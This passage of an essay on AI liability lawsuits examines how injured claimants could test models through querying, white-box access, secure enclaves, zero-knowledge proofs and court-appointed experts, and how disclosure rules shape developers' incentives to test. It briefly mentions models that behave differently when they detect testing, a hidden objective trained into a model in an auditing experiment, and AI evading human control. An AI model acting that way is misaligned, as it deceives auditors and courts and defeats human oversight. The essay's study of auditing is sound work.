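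The point about ruling out failures matters most when a developer has to prove its system is safe. An injured patient has to show that one kind of failure exists and how common it is, and querying the model is a good way to show both. Suppose her expert sends the patient's question 1,000 times and gets 30 dangerous answers. The true rate is probably between 2 and 4 per cent. If the expert then adds an instruction to refer dosing questions to a pharmacist and gets no dangerous answers in another 1,000 runs, the patient has evidence of a reasonable alternative design.

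The test must recreate the app as it was that night, including its standing instructions, the earlier messages in the conversation, and settings such as how much randomness the model uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that even basic access include such settings. Without them, the companies could say that the expert tested something else.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system in dispute. The paper also describes the results as faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong if the company controls the connection, or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

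Querying a model cannot show what the company knew or why the model gave a particular answer. In an experiment that Goyal and colleagues describe, teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. This difference in access would matter to a claimant who alleged that a developer had trained its chatbot to please users at the expense of their safety.

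An expert can run white-box tests without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run programs on the developer's computers that can inspect the model but not copy it. Or auditors could write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Some results would still have to stay on the developer's computers, because certain combinations of weights and internal calculations could let someone reconstruct the model. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to closed models. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI goes well beyond querying, since it covers training checkpoints and records.

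METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days there on seven questions agreed in advance, but could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not test how often it would do the same thing again.

### When the old version no longer runs

A developer may respond to a request for testing by saying that it has retired the model. Companies usually shut down older models because keeping them available costs money. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says its operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers.

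A developer can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic decided to keep offering that model, but The Decoder notes that it did not promise to do the same for future ones. The commitment to keep weights is voluntary and does not oblige Anthropic to run an old model for a claimant.

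Besides the stored weights, the patient's expert would need software that can still run them and the app company's instructions and filters from the same date. A court could reasonably order the companies to restore all this for a few days, which should cost far less than keeping the model available to the public indefinitely. If the claim is small, the cost would still be a reason not to order it.

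If nobody can restore the old version of the model, its logs are probably the best substitute. They contain its answers to similar questions from other patients, which amount to a test already run. Old test reports would help too.

### Checking which model answered

If the developer runs the expert's questions itself, it might use a newer or safer version of the model, by mistake or on purpose. Two techniques could detect this without revealing the weights.

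A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides a computation even from the computer's owner. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains that it is meant to keep the computation confidential and to run a program exactly as written. A test in the medication case might go as follows:

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights to the enclave.
2. The patient's expert sends encrypted questions, so the developer cannot prepare for them.
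3. The model runs inside the enclave, and only the answers come out.
4. The hardware produces a signed record, called an attestation, that ties the answers to the files that went in.

The attestation identifies each file by its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that uses this method for safety benchmarks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's hardware, and almost none for one with 70 billion.

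Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, and whoever houses the machine must guard it against physical tampering. If the developer owns the machine, the party with a motive to cheat has physical control of it. Having a neutral cloud company house the machine would solve that problem, but the developer would have to trust the company to protect the weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that frontier models run on many chips, so an auditor may learn too little from a reliable report from one of them.

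A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of protected hardware. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South and colleagues (2024) propose that a developer publish a hash of its secret weights and attach a proof to each result. Anyone can then check that the weights with that hash produced the result, without seeing the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output are slow to produce. For models the size of Meta's LLaMA-2, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 500 seconds per token, proving one 200-token answer would take about 28 hours, which a lawsuit could accommodate, but proving 1,000 answers one after another would take more than three years. Chen, Tang and Kang's *ZKTorch* (2025) produced proofs up to six times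 faster than a general-purpose system, but *Beyond Training* (2026) judged that the technique still needed research and development for frontier models. None of the four vendors studied in *Beyond Training* offered such proofs.

A check that takes less computation is to run the recorded answer through the model again and compare the internal calculations. The person checking needs access to the model, and a match shows only that the model could have produced the answer, not that it did.

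Neither an enclave nor a proof can show that the archived file is the version that answered the patient. For that, the developer would need to have recorded the model's hash at the time, ideally in the log of each conversation. Otherwise, the developer could supply a valid proof about the wrong model. It is unclear whether any court has used either technique to test an AI model. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, judges have relied on protective orders instead.

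### An expert appointed by the court

A federal judge can also appoint an expert to examine the model under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must share the findings with both sides and answer their questions under oath. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert's fee in shares that the judge sets. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a software copyright case that reached a federal appeals court in 1992, the trial judge appointed an MIT professor to help him compare two programs. It is unclear whether a judge has appointed an expert to test a developer's language model.

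In the medication case, the expert could visit the developer, use its deployment records to identify the version that answered the patient, and test that version with questions from both sides. The weights would stay on the developer's premises. Cen and colleagues list review by a neutral expert among the alternatives that a company could offer a claimant.

The parties would have to trust the neutral expert's skill, independence and information. Even a neutral reviewer can be misinformed, as NASA was about the memory in Toyota's cars. A jury may also give a neutral expert's opinion so much weight that a claimant struggles to correct a mistake in it. The patient's lawyers should therefore be able to choose some of the questions, see every answer and have their own expert examine the method. That costs more, but the judge can make the developer pay most of the neutral expert's fee.

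## Does the risk of disclosure make developers test more or less?

Disclosure orders and neutral experts can uncover only evidence that exists, and AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to run the tests that would produce it. They know that an injured person's lawyers may later read the results. Good results would help the developer in court, but bad ones could help the claimant. Scholars disagree about whether this leads developers to test more or less, and much depends on how courts treat a developer that did not test.

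### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that lawsuits can discourage the research that AI safety most needs. Companies already have a commercial reason to avoid bad news about their products. Tort law gives them another, because a test report can help a claimant prove that the product injured her and that the company knew of the risk, which may bring punitive damages on top of compensation.

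The same thing happens with chemicals and other dangerous products. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, gives two reasons why it matters more for AI. Regulators can require manufacturers of many other products to test them and report hazards, but AI developers face little regulation of this kind, even with the yearly audits that the Illinois legislature approved. AI companies also employ many of the leading experts on frontier models, so society relies on them to discover risks that they could be sued over. Some of the gravest risks, such as AI evading human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood.

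Strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence of causation would become even more damaging to the company. Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing between running a model on its own servers, which can log what users do, and publishing the weights. If an attacker uses downloaded weights, the victims will struggle to show which model helped. A strictly liable developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, it must also consider that a jury might find that choice careless.

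He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and should give officials or independent private firms the power to check that they do. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. He changed his mind because dangerous capabilities have begun to appear. He still wants negligence law to apply, but thinks it is not enough on its own.

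### Documentation as protection

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than what is common. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of due care. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court could treat voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, as evidence of reasonable practice. That guidance suggests having a plan to halt a generative AI system that poses unacceptable risks. A developer can defend itself with records showing that it had such a plan and followed it.

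Kierans and colleagues also draw on other industries. In research on nuclear security, judges, lawyers and insurers said that well-documented governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This evidence is useful, but it records what professionals expected and doesn't compare the results of lawsuits. Standards for aviation software make documentation compulsory, so we can learn little from that industry about what companies do when they have a choice. Japan's system of nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, another of the paper's examples, supports the pessimists because it encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued.

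The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death fits both accounts. OpenAI told the court that its GPT-4o model had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health. The family alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Records of those tests could support whichever side is right.

### When does testing pay?

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. A test costs the developer 2 units and reveals a hazard that is present one time in ten. Fixing the hazard costs 20 units, and leaving it unfixed causes 100 units of harm.

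Testing costs 4 on average (2 + 0.1 × 20) and prevents expected harm of 10 (0.1 × 100), so society is better off by 6 if the developer tests. But a developer that skips the test pays for the harm only if a claimant can prove her case. If the chance of that is *q*, the developer expects to pay 10*q*, so testing is cheaper for the developer only if *q* is above 0.4.

| How courts treat missing test records | *q* | Expected cost of skipping | Expected cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
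|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not count against the developer | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | Skip |
| They count heavily against the developer | 0.8 | 8 | 4 | Test |

Fear of disclosure plays a limited part here. A developer that finds the hazard will normally spend 20 to fix it, because a test report in its files would make a claim for 100 hard to defend against. Skipping the test avoids that commitment and is attractive because not knowing about the hazard costs the developer little. Kierans and colleagues are right that records protect a developer that tests and repairs, but that developer may still have spent more than a rival that did neither.

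The inference fails if the hazard has no affordable fix. Suppose the only remedy is to cancel the release, which would cost 150. A developer that found the hazard would rather pay the 100 in compensation. If its own report made the claimant certain to win, testing would cost 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12 on average, while skipping the test would cost at most 10. Testing would then not be worthwhile for the developer at any value of *q*, although the test results might let users or other companies protect themselves. This is close to Ramakrishnan's worry about risks that nobody yet knows how to control.

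### Imperfect tests and limited money

Suppose the test catches only eight hazards in ten. The developer spends 3.6 on testing and repairs, and the hazards it misses cause expected harm of 2. If courts conclude from clean test results that the developer was careful, it pays nothing for that harm, and testing is worthwhile when *q* is above 0.36. If the records instead help every claimant to win, for instance because they contain a warning that the company misread, *q* must exceed 0.56. Disclosure can therefore make a developer test more or less. A test that caught every hazard but wrongly flagged one sound system in ten would also raise the threshold, to 0.58, because it would cause needless repairs.

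*Insolvency.* A company with assets of 30 can lose no more than 30, so skipping the test costs it at most 3 on average. It will not pay 4 for testing even if every claimant is certain to win. Ramakrishnan describes a larger case, in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three levels of precaution. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures, assuming that the developer is strictly liable and cares only about money.

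| Precautions | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The developer chooses the basic precautions, which are the worst for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because a careful company may escape liability. The developer might then buy the advanced precautions, since paying $50 million to be certain of winning in court is cheaper than losing an expected $60 million. But even a certain win would not justify spending $200 million. His numbers support his case for regulation better than his preference for negligence. He adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim might take bigger risks, hoping to earn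 enough to survive.

A server failure can destroy the records of a developer that tested properly. Treating that developer like one that never tested is unfair, but an exception for accidents gives careless companies an excuse. Even with the exception, the inference makes testing worthwhile in the main example unless more than two-thirds of the developers that skipped the test can convince the court that they lost their records by accident.

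The effect on testing also depends on whether the rule covers tests that nobody ran. The US federal rule on lost electronic records applies only to records that once existed, so a court cannot use it to penalize a company for never testing.

If claimants usually settle for 60 per cent of what they could expect to win in court, skipping tests costs the developer 6*q*, and testing saves money only if *q* is above about 0.67. Hay and Spier (1997) point out in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay something to avoid the expense of proving its case, so a person with no valid claim may sue in the hope of a settlement. A developer with good records can resist such claims more cheaply, which gives it another reason to test.

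### The economics of the burden

Hay and Spier treat the burden of proof, by which they mean mainly the burden of production, as a way to save on litigation costs. Their rule is to put the burden on the claimant if

*chance that the defendant was careless × claimant's cost of proof < chance that it was careful × defendant's cost of proof*

and otherwise on the defendant. The court estimates both chances from what it knows about the accident. In their illustration, nine in ten defendants are careful and claimants' costs are 50 per cent higher than defendants'. The burden should then stay with the claimant unless carelessness is more than six times as likely as care to produce what the court has seen.

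The gap between the claimant's and the developer's costs of proof can be much wider in AI cases, especially when discovery is included, as it is in Hay and Spier's analysis. If nine in ten developers are careful and the accident is no evidence either way, the burden should shift to the developer once proof costs the claimant more than nine times what it costs the developer. If the accident is three times as likely after carelessness, the threshold falls to three times. In the medication case, the patient's expert might have to restore a retired model and question it thousands of times to learn something the company could read in its own test file.

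Hay and Spier also assume that both sides hold the same evidence, know what it shows and can present it cheaply. Under these assumptions, a careless defendant always loses and a careful one always wins, so moving the burden has no effect on how careful companies are. If the legal standard of care is efficient, companies meet it whoever has the burden. This corresponds to *q* = 1 in the testing example, where the developer tests without any special rule. The assumptions don't hold in AI cases, because the claimant lacks the evidence and the developer can decide not to create it. Hay and Spier don't claim that the result holds in practice.

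By contrast, the economic model in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico 2008) finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other side bears the burden of proof. That would leave the burden on the patient. But she can hardly meet it if the evidence would have come from a test the company never ran, so the finding is a better argument for giving claimants evidence than for leaving things as they are.

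Economists have also compared how much different liability rules encourage companies to learn about risks. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information, according to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). Under negligence, the outcome depends on details such as whether the court considers a company's decision to stay uninformed or only the precautions it took. A negligence rule for AI would therefore encourage testing more reliably if failing to test could count as carelessness.

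Insurance can weaken these incentives. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company may decline information about its own risks even when it is free. A company that learns its product is dangerous faces higher costs, while one that stays ignorant can insure against both an accident and the chance that its product is dangerous. Their model assumes that courts make no mistakes and that insurers can see how careful each company is. Insurers could make ignorance less attractive by demanding test results before offering cover.

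### Compulsory publication

A law that makes companies publish their test results can reduce testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a rule requiring companies to publish what they learn with one letting them stay silent.

More companies will test if they can hide bad results. Suppose a company would earn 25 from a product customers know is safe, 1 from one they know is dangerous, and 9 from one they know nobody has tested. The two test results are equally likely. If the company must publish, it earns an average of 13 with testing and 9 without, so the test is worth up to 4. If it may stay silent, customers treat silence as a bad sign, but an uncertain one, since some silent companies have not tested. Say silence brings a profit of 6. A company that tests then earns 25 or 6, which averages 15.5, while one that doesn't test earns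 6, so the test is worth up to 9.5.

Society may gain or lose from this, because customers see more good news and less bad news. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion when companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect, because customers who are always compensated don't need to know the risk. That result depends on full compensation. If only one victim in five can prove her claim, customers still need the information.

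Disclosure in a lawsuit is different because it may reach only the other side's lawyers. The model's basic version also leaves out repairs, since information affects only prices and who buys the product. For AI, most of a test's value may come from fixing the problems it finds.

### Privilege, compulsion, inference or outside testers?

| Remedy | Effect in the main example, where *q* starts at 0.2 | Main weakness |
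|---|---|---|
| Privilege for test results | None, because skipping stays cheap | Claimants lose evidence, and a company may find a hazard and ignore it |
| Mandatory testing | Works if the expected penalty for skipping exceeds 2 | The regulator must know what to test for |
| Adverse inference | Raises the cost of skipping from 2 to 8 | Little effect on a company that cannot pay |
| Independent testers | No change in cost, but the developer finds it harder to lose or slant the records | Testers may depend on the developer |

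Lawyer-client privilege does not normally cover routine safety tests, but a legislature could create a separate privilege that keeps them out of court. The federal RISE Act would do nearly the reverse by protecting developers that publish documentation. A new privilege would encourage testing where the records would hurt the developer in court. If *q* is 0.5, skipping the test that catches eight hazards in ten costs the developer 5. If the records would let every claimant win, testing costs 5.6 and the developer skips it. If the records stay out of court and claimants' chances remain at 0.5, testing costs 4.6 and the developer goes ahead. Expected harm then falls from 10 to 2, but a person injured by a hazard that the test missed loses her best evidence.

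The best support for such a privilege would be evidence from other industries that people reported more hazards once the law protected their reports from use in lawsuits. Kierans and colleagues discuss aviation software, nuclear power, healthcare and cybersecurity, but they don't compare reporting before and after such protection. The closest practice in their paper is coordinated disclosure of software flaws, which gives a developer time to repair a flaw before the public learns of it. Because this only delays publication, it cannot show how permanent protection would affect reporting.

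Mandatory testing avoids the developer's calculation about whether to test, provided that someone enforces it. If inspectors catch one in ten companies that skip the test, the fine in the main example must be more than 20. Officials must also choose the right tests, and the rules can be too narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. A rule for dosing apps could require test questions about common drugs but none about the patient's blood thinner.

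Mandatory testing also works poorly when the results are privileged. A company that has found the hazard will pay 20 to fix it only if it expects to pay more in compensation otherwise. If privilege hides the test report and *q* stays at 0.2, the company expects to pay exactly 20 in compensation and gains nothing from the repair. A law that required testing but kept the results secret would therefore have to require repairs too.

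An adverse inference needs no inspectors and costs the developer nothing unless someone is hurt. The Future of Life Institute's model product bill allows one when records, including test results, are missing. The inference would encourage testing most if judges also drew it against developers that had never run an obvious test. Ramakrishnan suggests relying even less on the company's files. Courts would apply a version of *res ipsa loquitur* when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, or go further and make the developer prove that it was careful. Either approach would raise *q* whether or not the developer had kept records, so the developer would gain less from having none.

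He also suggests that legislatures could increase damages if a developer did not take reasonable steps to discover and report the harm it caused. This could help with the hazard that has no affordable fix. If *q* is 0.8 for a company that skipped the test, damages would have to rise by more than half before testing became cheaper. For catastrophes, he would consider making directors personally liable if they had not hired independent investigators. That would put some of their own money at stake when the company cannot pay. Ramakrishnan doubts, however, that any change to liability rules would be enough.

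Independent testers can choose questions that the developer would rather avoid, and can keep their own copies of the results. But Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the best-known testing organisations, and that some probably still own shares in those companies. Testers also have a reason not to offend the companies, because they need the companies' permission to test. A legal right of access would remove the need for permission, but testers would still have former colleagues at the companies and may still own shares in them.
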